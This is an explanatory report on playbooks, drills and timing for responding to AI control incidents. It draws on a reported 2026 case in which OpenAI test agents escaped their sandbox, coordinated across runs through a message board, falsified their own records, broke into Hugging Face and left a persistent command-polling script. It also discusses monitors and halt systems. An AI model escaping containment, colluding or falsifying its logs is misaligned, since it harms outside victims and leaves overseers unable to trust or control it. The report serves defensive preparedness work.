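According to CyberScoop, the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. They also warn developers against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on such monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. A practical compromise is to have AI monitors read everything, set fixed technical limits that do not depend on a model's judgement, and have people check a sample and every serious alert.

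The agencies count an agent's significant uninstructed actions as a control incident, even if the agent broke only implicit limits and affected no one outside the company. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent steals a file because someone hid an instruction to do so on a web page, the agencies treat the attack as the primary cause and do not count the theft as a control incident.

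The guidance also covers near-misses. If an agent tries to reach the internet and a firewall blocks it, that is probably only a near-miss. The incident OpenAI's staff found on 27 June was more than a near-miss, because the company's agents were already using the package server to reach other machines.

When NSA announced the guidance, it used a looser definition, "significant actions with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer could read that as excluding anything that stays inside the laboratory, so the guidance's own wording is a better basis for a trigger.

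The guidance's central distinction is between a computer system as the target of an incident and an AI system as its source. A playbook for a target should start with the point of entry, while a playbook for a source should start with the agent, because the organizations responsible for each can do different things. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident of both kinds. Hugging Face could close the security holes and replace its credentials, but it could not stop the agents from trying another way in or attacking someone else. OpenAI could stop the agents everywhere at once, and it had the record of their reasoning.

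The definition is hard to apply in the first hour, when responders often can't tell whether an agent acted on its own or followed an attacker's hidden instruction. The opening steps should therefore be the same in both cases, and classification can wait until the agent has stopped.

The agencies also left the severity scale for future work. Until someone supplies one, developers may rate the severity of similar incidents differently, and a national CERT will have trouble comparing their reports.

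Another complaint, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance tells developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is written for the organisations that train, test or deploy agents. A hospital that finds someone else's agent in its network still has to work from ordinary guidance on break-ins.

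### The Japanese approach

CoSAI and the American agencies both tell an organisation what to do. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) also offers a way to rate how ready it is. Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), published in January, is for organisations that use AI in their business. It rates a system by observability, meaning how well staff can follow what the AI is doing and why, and by controllability, meaning how precisely they can limit the damage. The two scales produce four situations:

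| | Staff can control the AI | Staff cannot control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can observe the AI | Ideal: they find the fault and stop only that part | Limited control: they see the fault but cannot intervene |
| Staff cannot observe the AI | Limited observation: they cannot find the cause, so they stop too much | Unmanaged: they can do neither |

Limited observation is the least obvious of the four. A bank that can switch off its AI system but can't tell which part is failing will probably switch off the whole system, and Japan AISI considers such excessive shutdowns a serious problem.

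The rating does not cover whether anyone decides to act. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could see some of what the agents were doing but judged that they did not need to stop the run. Better monitoring might have changed their minds, but they also had no rule requiring a halt when they saw those signs. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a presentation to NIST's workshop by the institute's chief researcher, acknowledges that the approach book does not specifically describe how to assess an organisation's readiness, as opposed to a system's.

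### OpenAI's revised protocol

OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about its own organisation after July. Its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either the security or the safety category, and recognising it took knowledge from several specialist teams. In August OpenAI promised to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing safety incident plan, with four parts:

- *Escalation triggers*, graded by severity. They include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs, and getting past another company's security controls.
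- *An escalation protocol*, which takes an alert, or something an employee has noticed, to the right people.
- *Named ownership*, so that each team knows whether it must join the response.
- *Decision rights* over pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying those affected and approving the restart.

The message board, whose importance OpenAI's leaders missed in June and July, would now be a trigger in its own right.

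OpenAI also expects its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

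This reverses the usual burden of proof, so the on-call engineer no longer has to show that something is wrong before stopping a run, which is hard to do at night with partial information. But the two limits together allow an hour, and the agents in July had working Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data from the company. For the most serious triggers, software should stop the agent first and then page a person.

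The agencies want executives to make decisions such as stopping a run, which may seem to conflict with giving engineers that power. A playbook could reconcile the two by letting the on-call engineer stop an internal experiment but requiring an executive to restart it. Restarting calls for more caution because it can cause a second incident, while a mistaken stop wastes some computing time. This works less well for a product in use, where stopping can also do harm.

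### How the steps change for AI

The biggest change to the evidence step is that investigators can't count on making the AI system repeat what it did. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Its surroundings also change, so to replay one agent's run from July, an investigator would have needed the message board exactly as that agent found it. CoSAI therefore advises companies to keep the model's raw output, the user's requests, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the settings, and a log of every outside tool the agent used.

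An agent's transcripts are better evidence than a human intruder usually leaves, because they often include the agent's reasoning. But some of OpenAI's agents falsified part of their own record, so a company also needs logs that the agent cannot access. CoSAI adds that an attacker can target the AI tools that analyse the evidence, and suggests running those tools in an isolated environment. Transcripts also take up storage and may contain customers' private data. A company has to decide how long to keep them when it designs the system, because it cannot recover deleted transcripts after an incident.

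CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, but this may be too slow when an agent is still breaking into systems. If transcripts are continuously saved to a separate location, responders can contain the incident immediately. They can also cut the agent's network connection and freeze its machine without wiping it, which stops the activity and preserves the contents of memory.

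Containment is harder when customers depend on the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early incident response framework for advanced models, addresses this problem. It describes measures ranging from restricting particular users or features to shutting a model down, and recommends that developers make clear to customers beforehand that such measures are possible. The framework applies only where the developer controls access to the model, so it is of little use for models that anyone can download.

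CoSAI's response options depend on how the system works. If an attacker has planted something in a chatbot's memory, staff can clear the memory. If the problem is in documents the system looks up, they can quarantine them. They can also remove an agent's tools but still let it answer questions. Nimura recommends stopping only the affected parts and having people do the work of those parts in the meantime. That requires people who still know how to do the work, so a customer needs its own page in the playbook.

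The developer can also roll back to an earlier version of the model, but this is less dependable than rolling back ordinary software. The earlier model may have the same tendency because it had similar training, and customers may have built their systems around the newer one.

OpenAI's response in early July failed at the last step, proving that a repair works before restarting. Its engineers rebuilt the package server, removed the shared password that agents had exploited and blocked the vulnerable routes. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which would have suggested that the repair had worked. About 35 hours later, after evaluations had resumed, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt server. The agents then used a separate, previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and reach Hugging Face.

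The repair had closed the old hole, but the agents were still inclined to look for ways out and were good at finding them. After a control incident, the developer therefore needs to test the repair, have people, or other AI agents in a safe setting, look for new routes, and get some evidence that the agents' behaviour has changed. CoSAI recommends restoring a service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at key stages.

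### A worked example

In an invented example, a company's AI agent handles purchasing for 400 organisations, including hospitals. At 02:10 one Saturday, a monitor detects that one hospital's agent has logged in to a glove supplier's website as an administrator, using a password it found in an old email. The agent has moved the hospital's order ahead of everyone else's, which nobody told it to do.

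| When | Trigger | Decision | Who decides | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour, 02:10 | Agent logs in with a password nobody gave it | Open a serious case; block further changes at the supplier | On-call engineer | Page security and AI specialists; ask the hospital whether it authorised the login |
| First hour, 02:40 | Nobody has shown that the alert is false | Freeze this hospital's agent and keep its transcript | On-call engineer | Tell the hospital's duty manager that the agent is off and to order by hand |
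| First hour, 03:00 | Logs show the same behaviour at two other customers | Switch off logins to outside websites for all 400 customers; leave other functions on | Incident commander | Send all customers the prepared notice; give three suppliers the account names and login times |
| First day, noon | Suppliers confirm altered orders | Classify it as a control incident that has harmed outsiders | Incident commander, with legal advice | Send indicators to the national CERT and first notices to the authorities |
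| First day, evening | Agent misbehaves in 6 of 200 replays; the older model does too | Keep logins off; do not go back to the older model | Incident commander | Tell customers when to expect the next update |
| First week, Thursday | Repaired agent passes 3,000 replays; outside testers find no new route | Restore logins for 20 customers, none of them hospitals | Named executive, advised by a tester who did not build the repair | Explain to customers and suppliers what changed and what remains uncertain |
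| First week, Friday | Another unauthorised login | Switch logins off again | On-call engineer | Reuse Saturday's notice |

The on-call engineer can stop one customer's agent but not everyone's, because a wider shutdown could also do harm, for example by leaving a hospital unable to order supplies. The incident commander decides whether to stop the agent for all customers, and limits any such shutdown to the function that caused the trouble. Within the first hour, suppliers learn which accounts to check. They don't need to know anything about the model to do this. The playbook would also include any legal deadlines for later notices.

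Testing a repair takes many replays. Before the repair, the agent misbehaved 3 per cent of the time. Twenty clean replays would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired agent would pass all twenty more than half the time (0.97^20 is about 0.54). If the replays are independent, then after *n* clean ones a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For the 3,000 clean replays, that limit is 0.1 per cent.

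That figure applies only to the situation in the replays, in which an agent is short of gloves and has found an old password. It is weak evidence about an agent that is short of something else and finds another way to jump the queue. The company therefore restarts with 20 customers, and the on-call engineer can reverse the executive's decision on Friday without calling a meeting.

### An incident nobody planned for

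That example is an easy test because the playbook's author also invented the incident. The July break-in is a fairer test of CoSAI's framework, which came out about nine months earlier. The framework's list of incident types includes "rogue agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions, but it illustrates this with an agent that closes a curtain when its user says thanks. None of its six sample playbooks covers such an agent. Five cover people tampering with an AI system's training data, instructions, memory or reference documents. The sixth covers an attacker who steals cloud credentials by tricking a server into making requests. OpenAI's agents used that kind of trick on the package server, but a responder following this playbook would have been looking for an outsider.

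The general parts of the framework would have been more useful. The chart of who may take a model offline applies whatever the model has done, and so does the advice to disable an agent's tools. Japan AISI expects many AI incidents to look like ordinary cyber incidents when staff first detect them, so responders will often open the wrong playbook. That mistake does less damage if every playbook starts with the same page of instructions for stopping the activity, saving the evidence and reaching the people who can decide what to do next.

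That shared page has to be detailed enough for a junior technician, who may be the only person on duty on a Saturday night. Nelson and colleagues suggest testing procedures periodically for accuracy and using them to train new staff. A manager who watches a new employee try to follow the page will soon see which steps are too vague.

Whether more detail makes a playbook useful in an unforeseen incident depends on what the detail is about. The exact command that halts a test run, the location of the transcripts and the deputy commander's telephone number are useful in almost any incident, and they are what an inexperienced person is least likely to know. A long description of how an attack unfolds doesn't help if the next one unfolds differently.

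Even OpenAI's new rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so a responder could have called the alert a false positive and let the run continue. The rule would work better if responders had to show that the agents were within their permitted limits, even if the activity looked normal. On 27 June, they would have had to explain why agents in separate test runs were leaving one another messages.

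A stricter rule will stop some harmless experiments. If that happens every week, tired staff will start looking for reasons to dismiss alerts. A developer can guard against this by requiring engineers to sign a one-line reason for each alert they dismiss, and having someone from another team read those reasons each Monday.

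## Tabletop exercises and what they have shown

An organisation can cheaply test whether its staff would follow a playbook by having them rehearse an invented incident. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond meet, hear how the incident unfolds and say what they would do at each point. Governments have rehearsed computer emergencies for at least twenty years, and in 2024 the US government held its first tabletop exercise on AI with companies.

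### How an exercise runs

The organisers first decide what they want to learn. A useful objective is one they can check afterwards, such as finding out whether the on-call engineer would stop a test run without asking anyone. "Improve readiness" is too vague to check. The organisers then write a scenario that leads to the decision they want to test and invite the people who would have to make it. Lawyers, press officers and managers usually take part as well as technical staff.

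During the exercise, a facilitator describes the opening situation and then releases new information at set times. These pieces of information, called "injects", might include a log entry, an angry customer's email or a call from a journalist. Because the injects come gradually, players have to decide before they know everything, as they would in a real incident. Observers note what the players decide and how long they take.

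Before leaving, the players hold a debrief, called a "hotwash", to discuss what went wrong. The organisers combine these comments with the observers' notes in an after-action report. The report should end with a list of fixes, each with an owner and a deadline. Otherwise, problems that everyone agrees on, such as an outdated telephone list, may never be fixed.

Players in a tabletop exercise describe what they would do, while staff in a live drill actually do it, such as paging the head of security, switching a system off or restoring it from a backup. A drill can therefore reveal outdated contact numbers, broken equipment, missing permissions and how long each step takes. Drills cost more than tabletops and can disrupt real work. A tabletop takes a few hours and is better at exposing disagreements about who makes a decision, because the players have time to argue.

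A live test can also show whether anyone notices the incident. In 2026 a CISA "red team", whose members imitate attackers, got into the networks of a water facility and a government organisation. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water facility quickly detected and blocked the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A tabletop would probably have missed this failure, because the facilitator announces the alert to people who are already paying attention.

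### Cyber Storm and its recurring findings

The largest American series, Cyber Storm, falls between a tabletop and a live drill. Players work from their own offices and contact one another as they would in a real emergency, but the attack is fictional and the exercise does not touch live systems. The series began in 2006 with 500 participants, and CISA planned a tenth exercise with 2,000 for autumn 2026, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*.

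CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a three-day exercise in April 2024 with more than 2,200 participants from over 200 organisations. In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes attacked food companies and others through badly configured cloud services (computing rented from providers such as Amazon or Microsoft).

Many of the failures had little to do with technology. Some organisations had no procedure that specified whom to contact, or depended on an experienced commander who was absent. Others lost their main means of communication in the scenario and had no documented backup. Many players could not work out whom to call at other organisations, so some coordination between organisations never happened.

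Cloud companies sent staff to the exercise to answer customers' questions, but received far fewer than they expected. CISA suggests that some players managed without help and that others had not yet traced the attack to the cloud when the exercise ended. Many customers were also surprised by how little a provider can see of what happens inside the systems they rent. An AI developer's customers may have similar misconceptions about what the developer can see, and an exercise is an easy way to find out.

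Some 2024 findings closely resemble those of the first exercise. In 2006 US-CERT received so much information that it struggled to keep everyone informed while also doing deeper technical analysis, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber Storm exercise challenged coordination, communications* (2006). Classified information made it harder for agencies to coordinate with one another and with companies.

Eighteen years later, companies and state governments complained that federal agencies withheld sensitive information even from staff with security clearances. Some industry sharing centres had passed a member's information to the government, which then asked them not to share it with their other members. Players also found that officials took far too long to choose Traffic Light Protocol labels, often for information that was already public. Outside the exercise, 13 of 21 organisations in a 2023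 GAO review cited by CISA also reported that limited sharing of classified or sensitive information was a problem.

Confusion about the government's role has also persisted. The third exercise, in 2010, tested a new national plan for responding to cyber incidents, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*, a history of the series. In 2024, CISA still found that players poorly understood how federal agencies would coordinate under national plans.

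A finding can recur even when earlier participants learned from it, because Cyber Storm concentrates on a different industry each time. Many of the food companies were new to it in 2024. If one of them had no backup telephone list, the banks might still have fixed theirs. The trouble over classified information is harder to excuse, because the federal government has taken part every time and makes the rules.

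The way CISA writes its recommendations may contribute. In the chapters on cloud security and internal procedures, it addresses broad groups such as "organizations" and "cloud customers" and sets no dates, so no particular company has to report back.

### Cyber Europe

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a comparable series called Cyber Europe. About 5,000 people took part in the June 2024 exercise, which simulated a two-day attack on energy companies. Companies reported incidents effectively to their national authorities and CSIRTs, but observers saw no evidence that energy companies in different countries exchanged information with one another.

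One inject concerned a gas storage incident affecting two countries. No procedure existed for activating measures across the border, although new rules provided one for electricity. Observers also found no clear evidence that the teams receiving reports had asked whether other countries were affected. A CERT that failed to ask this in an AI control incident could leave the agent running in the country where its developer was based.

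ENISA's after-action report lists repairs with owners and deadlines, though the deadlines depend on budgets. But all eight items are about how the exercise is run, such as giving players more feedback, and none requires anyone to write the missing gas procedure. ENISA says it can usually only advise, and that companies and national governments have to make such repairs. It has offered to let them replay parts of the scenario to check whether their changes work. That would be a better test than a new scenario, because the organisers could compare the two attempts.

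### Exercises about AI

CISA held its first AI exercise with companies in June 2024. Participants spent four hours working through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. In a second exercise that year, CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. It published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers the scenarios for others to reuse and lists the exercises' aims, but it doesn't report how the participants performed.

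In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, Lucas praised CISA's organisation and wanted more such events, but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. Lucas suggested asking what specific information each party lacks. In July 2026, the missing information for OpenAI and Hugging Face was a single host name and its owner.

CISA's exercises would not have prepared either company well for that incident. The playbook's definition of an AI incident, quoted by Raunak and Cihon, covers threats to an AI system, to other systems it enables and to the information they hold. A developer using this definition would rehearse an attack on its own model, but might never practise discovering that its model had attacked someone else.

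*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play with no attacker from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In the role-play, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave diplomatic consequences. An accident is a sensible scenario, since 95 per cent of the 169 publicly reported AI incidents in In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis were unintentional.

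The players have to decide what to do with a tool that may be wrong, when finding the cause could take weeks. Brennen recommends writing a "short-term containment plan" before any AI system goes into use, to cover the time until the cause is found. The presentation gives no results from the sessions, but a company could repeat an exercise this short every few months.

The research organisation RAND has gone furthest in rehearsing a loss of control over AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI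 agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if the AI agents were acting on their own. Since they could not easily do both, they asked for a fast way to trace an agent to its owner. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government knew which those were or could switch them off. They thought the United States had no plan for responding to such an attack and lacked the means to carry out a response.

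The exercise recorded what the players asked for but did not test whether any of it would work. RAND classed 33 of the 50 players as analysts rather than current or former officials, so the belief that the government had no plan was partly an outsiders' view.

More serving officials took part in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The ministers then had much less to gain from putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

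The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and did not know which of their countries' essential systems were most exposed. They found that giving practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than issuing a broad public warning or saying nothing. The confusion over the encryption warnings of December 2026 supports that conclusion.

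Other exercises have used similar settings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. RAND has since repeated its format with a scenario about AI and a dangerous virus, described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

Most of these exercises cast players as ministers or presidential advisers. In the summer of 2026, however, on-call staff at OpenAI had to make the most important early decisions. Companies seldom publish their own rehearsals, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers practise such decisions.

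### Whether exercises improve the response

Participants generally think exercises are worthwhile. After Cyber Europe 2024, 92 per cent of the players who answered said that it had significantly improved their readiness. Sixty per cent of those who had played before felt prepared or extremely prepared for the exercise, compared with 30 per cent of newcomers. One state agency told CISA that Cyber Storm had improved its defences "tenfold", though such an improvement would be hard to measure.

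Such answers are weak evidence of performance. ENISA's figures cover about 64 per cent of players, and the rest may have been less enthusiastic. Organisations that come back for a second exercise may have been better prepared to begin with. ENISA found a gap between how prepared players felt and how prepared they were, especially among newcomers. Extra confidence could do harm if it made a team slower to ask for help.

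Health agencies have studied exercises for longer, but their evidence has the same weakness. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, most of them about a single exercise. The data came mostly from participant surveys and organisers' reflections, and only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. One study surveyed participants again one and six months later, which can at least show whether they remembered what they had learned.

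Chambers and colleagues looked for ways to run better exercises, so they excluded studies that reported only outcomes. They cite earlier work showing that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence and help organisations find gaps in their plans. They call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research, with only a few studies, mostly about hospitals and first responders.

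Studying more exercises has not solved the problem. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises with American health departments, but they too relied on self-evaluations, evaluation forms and after-action reports. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, came closer to showing whether exercises help in a real emergency by surveying and interviewing health staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. But staff can report only whether they think an earlier exercise helped, because they cannot know how they would have done without it.

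Research on cyber incidents is at an earlier stage. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses 105 studies, selected from 457 publications, to classify the factors that may affect an organisation's response. It presents this classification as groundwork that researchers need before they can form hypotheses about what makes a response better.

On this evidence, exercises are a good way to find gaps and probably teach people something about their own plans. Little is known about whether they speed up the response to a real incident. The effect must also depend on whether anyone fixes the gaps.

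Fixes came too late for the problems found in Crimson Contagion, a 2019 pandemic exercise that the US Department of Health and Human Services ran with other federal agencies and twelve states. In the scenario, an influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. In a draft report that October, the department described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and warned that the country could not produce enough protective equipment and other medical supplies.

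Doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19 three months later. Hospitals ran short of masks, and in March 2020 the government transferred leadership of the response from the health department to its disaster agency. Officials could not have built enough mask factories in three months, but they could have settled who was in charge. An after-action report should list quick fixes like this first, so that the expensive ones don't delay them.

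In a smaller example from AI, players in a RAND tabletop exercise asked in 2025 for a quick way to trace an agent to its owner. Hugging Face needed such a method in July 2026 and still did not have one.

### A possible exercise for an AI control incident

A more useful AI exercise would rehearse the first two hours of such an incident, with the people who would be on duty. The players would be a responder at the victim company, the duty officer at a national CERT, and an on-call engineer and an incident commander at each of two AI developers. They would sit in separate rooms and could reach one another only through the contact details they already had. Only one developer's agents would have carried out the break-in, and neither developer would know whose.

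| Minute | Inject | Who receives it | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An unknown agent is copying files; the logs contain a host name | Victim | Time until the CERT has the host name |
| 10 | A monitor reports network scanning during a hacking test | Both developers | Time until each engineer stops the run or shows that the agents are within their limits |
| 30 | The incident commander does not answer the telephone | Responsible developer | Whether a deputy takes over |
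| 60 | A journalist asks whose agent it was | Victim and CERT | Whether their answers agree |

The main decision comes at minute 10, when each engineer, not yet knowing about the victim, has half an hour to decide whether to stop a run that may be behaving normally. The exercise includes the second developer because participants expect a disaster and will tend to stop everything. Observers should count unnecessary shutdowns as well as missed ones, and the organisers should include some harmless alerts.

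The best single measure of success would be the time from the victim's first call until the responsible developer recognises its own host name. Observers can time this directly, without relying on how confident participants feel. If it takes three hours because the CERT has no weekend number for the developer, somebody can get that number on Monday.

Each developer should then test the same steps in a live drill. For example, the developer could page the on-call engineer one Saturday night and ask them to stop a harmless test run with the real command. Staff should know that such drills happen, but not when.

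A large developer could also use these drills to produce some of the missing evidence. One with twelve on-call teams, for example, could pick six at random to do the tabletop, page all twelve without notice three months later, and compare how long each takes to stop the run. If the tabletop had no effect, all six rehearsed teams would be faster than the other six only once in 924 draws, so that result would be unlikely to be luck. A smaller difference would take more rounds to confirm. The other six teams could do the tabletop afterwards, so none would miss the training.

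## What standing response cannot speed up

An on-call team that practises stopping test runs will probably get quicker at it. Whether an incident ends much sooner as a result depends on how long everything else takes.

A response has seven steps. Someone detects unusual activity, recognises what it is, notifies the people who can act, and decides what to do. Responders then contain the activity, repair its cause and install the repair on every system with the same fault. If each step waits for the one before it, the total time is a sum:

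total = detect + recognise + notify + decide + contain + repair + install

Preparation usually speeds up only some of these steps. Suppose they made up a share *p* of the old total and now go *s* times as fast. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

The term 1 − *p* is the time that preparation did not affect, and the total cannot fall below it. If a team makes half of the work ten times as fast, the response still takes 55 per cent as long as before. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a program.

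### The arithmetic of July 2026

According to OpenAI's published timeline, its agents first got internal data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37 on 19 July, 205 hours later. The alert that prompted the shutdown came 5.6 hours before that, so the time from the alert to the first shutdowns was 2.7 per cent of the total. The table shows how long the whole period would have lasted if one part had gone faster.

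| Part that goes faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5.6 hours after the alert | 202 hours | 200 hours | 199 hours |
| The 199.4 hours before the alert | 105 hours | 26 hours | 5.6 hours |

Acting on the alert immediately would have saved less than 3 per cent of the time. It would still have helped OpenAI a good deal, because the damage was not spread evenly over that time. The agents read the company's stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, and took control of an underlying machine about an hour later. If staff had stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, they would have prevented both.

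The worst hours for Hugging Face came at the start. Agents ran their first command on its servers at 16:07 on 11 July, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters of its machines. Even if OpenAI had detected the activity ten times as fast, it would have stopped the runs about an hour too late to prevent the agents from getting that access.

Earlier recognition would have saved much more time. If a coordination centre had passed Hugging Face's indicators to OpenAI as soon as the intrusion ended on 13 July, and OpenAI had taken the same 5.6 hours to act, the total would have been 63 hours. That is 69 per cent less, though still too late to help Hugging Face. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the danger on 27 June or 5 July and kept the tests switched off, the 205 hours would never have started.

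The sum assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they don't have to. A team that can safely stop an agent can do so before understanding it. OpenAI, for example, stopped the runs on 19 July and recognised the connection to Hugging Face only the next day.

### Worms that spread faster than people can react

Some incidents are nearly over before anyone can begin to respond. A worm that picks its targets at random spreads much as an infection does in a crowd where everyone meets everyone else. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. A probe from an infected machine adds to the total only if it reaches a vulnerable machine that the worm has not infected yet, so the share grows at the rate

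d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

Here β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The solution is the logistic curve, in which *T* is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines:

*i*(*t*) = e^(β(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(β(*t* − *T*)))

At first almost every vulnerable machine is uninfected, and the number of infections doubles every 0.69/β seconds. Later, most probes that reach a vulnerable machine find it already infected, and the number of infections levels off. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), calculate β as *rN*/2³², where *r* is the number of probes an infected machine sends per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible Internet addresses, about 4.3 billion.

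The Slammer worm showed how large β could get. It started shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. For Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001, the number doubled every 37 minutes.

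*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) traces the difference to how the two worms sent probes. Code Red opened a connection to each target and waited for an answer. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a β of 0.07 per second and a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured time.

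At 8.5 seconds per doubling, the number of infected machines would grow from one to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. In practice, the worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because it had clogged the networks it travelled on, but it still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

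Within an hour, which is fast by ordinary standards, many network managers were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic. The traffic was easy to identify and used a channel that few essential services needed. Blocking it relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. If the worm had stopped probing after ten minutes, people might have taken hours or days just to identify the attack.

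In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, which sent ten probes a second, to find how quickly a defence would need to react. They counted a defence as successful if it held the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours. A defence that blocked the addresses of infected machines had to react within 20 minutes. One that recognised and filtered the worm's own traffic had two hours, because a single description of the worm was enough to stop every copy. Against a worm sending 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to begin within two minutes. Slammer comes close to that case, because speed of spread depends on the probe rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines, and Slammer sent more probes but had fewer machines to infect.

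Even two minutes is optimistic, because in the simulation every network in the world started filtering at once. In a more realistic version, only the 100 largest networks filtered, covering 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. A worm sending 100 probes a second still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, however fast the networks reacted.

A person can barely read an alert and telephone a colleague in two minutes. People can prevent such an outbreak by patching beforehand and can clean up afterwards, but only an automatic defence can contain it while it is spreading. Containment is also easier to automate than repair, because a program can identify a worm's traffic without any analysis of the flaw the worm exploits. However, an automatic filter will sometimes block legitimate traffic. If Slammer had travelled as ordinary web traffic, filtering it could have done more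 harm than the worm.

OpenAI's agents were much slower than Slammer. After they first obtained Hugging Face's data, more than eleven hours passed before they ran a command on its servers, which was enough time for people to intervene if they had known. An agent that could copy itself onto new machines might spread much as a worm does, with a doubling time that depended on how long each break-in took. People might keep up if each break-in took a day, but not if it took a minute.

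### Halting a model in 35 seconds

Stopping the agents is one step a developer can make almost immediate. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every research job in which a model is producing output. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails too.

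The halt takes 35 seconds once somebody decides on it, and OpenAI's response rules allow up to an hour for that decision. If staff use the whole hour, the halt accounts for about 1 per cent of the total time, so making it instant would save almost nothing. Letting a monitor trigger the halt would save far more, because nobody would have to decide first.

Halting a model also does not remove whatever its agents have installed elsewhere. In July the agents put a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If the agents had been switched off, the script would have received no new commands from them, but it would have kept checking until somebody removed it.

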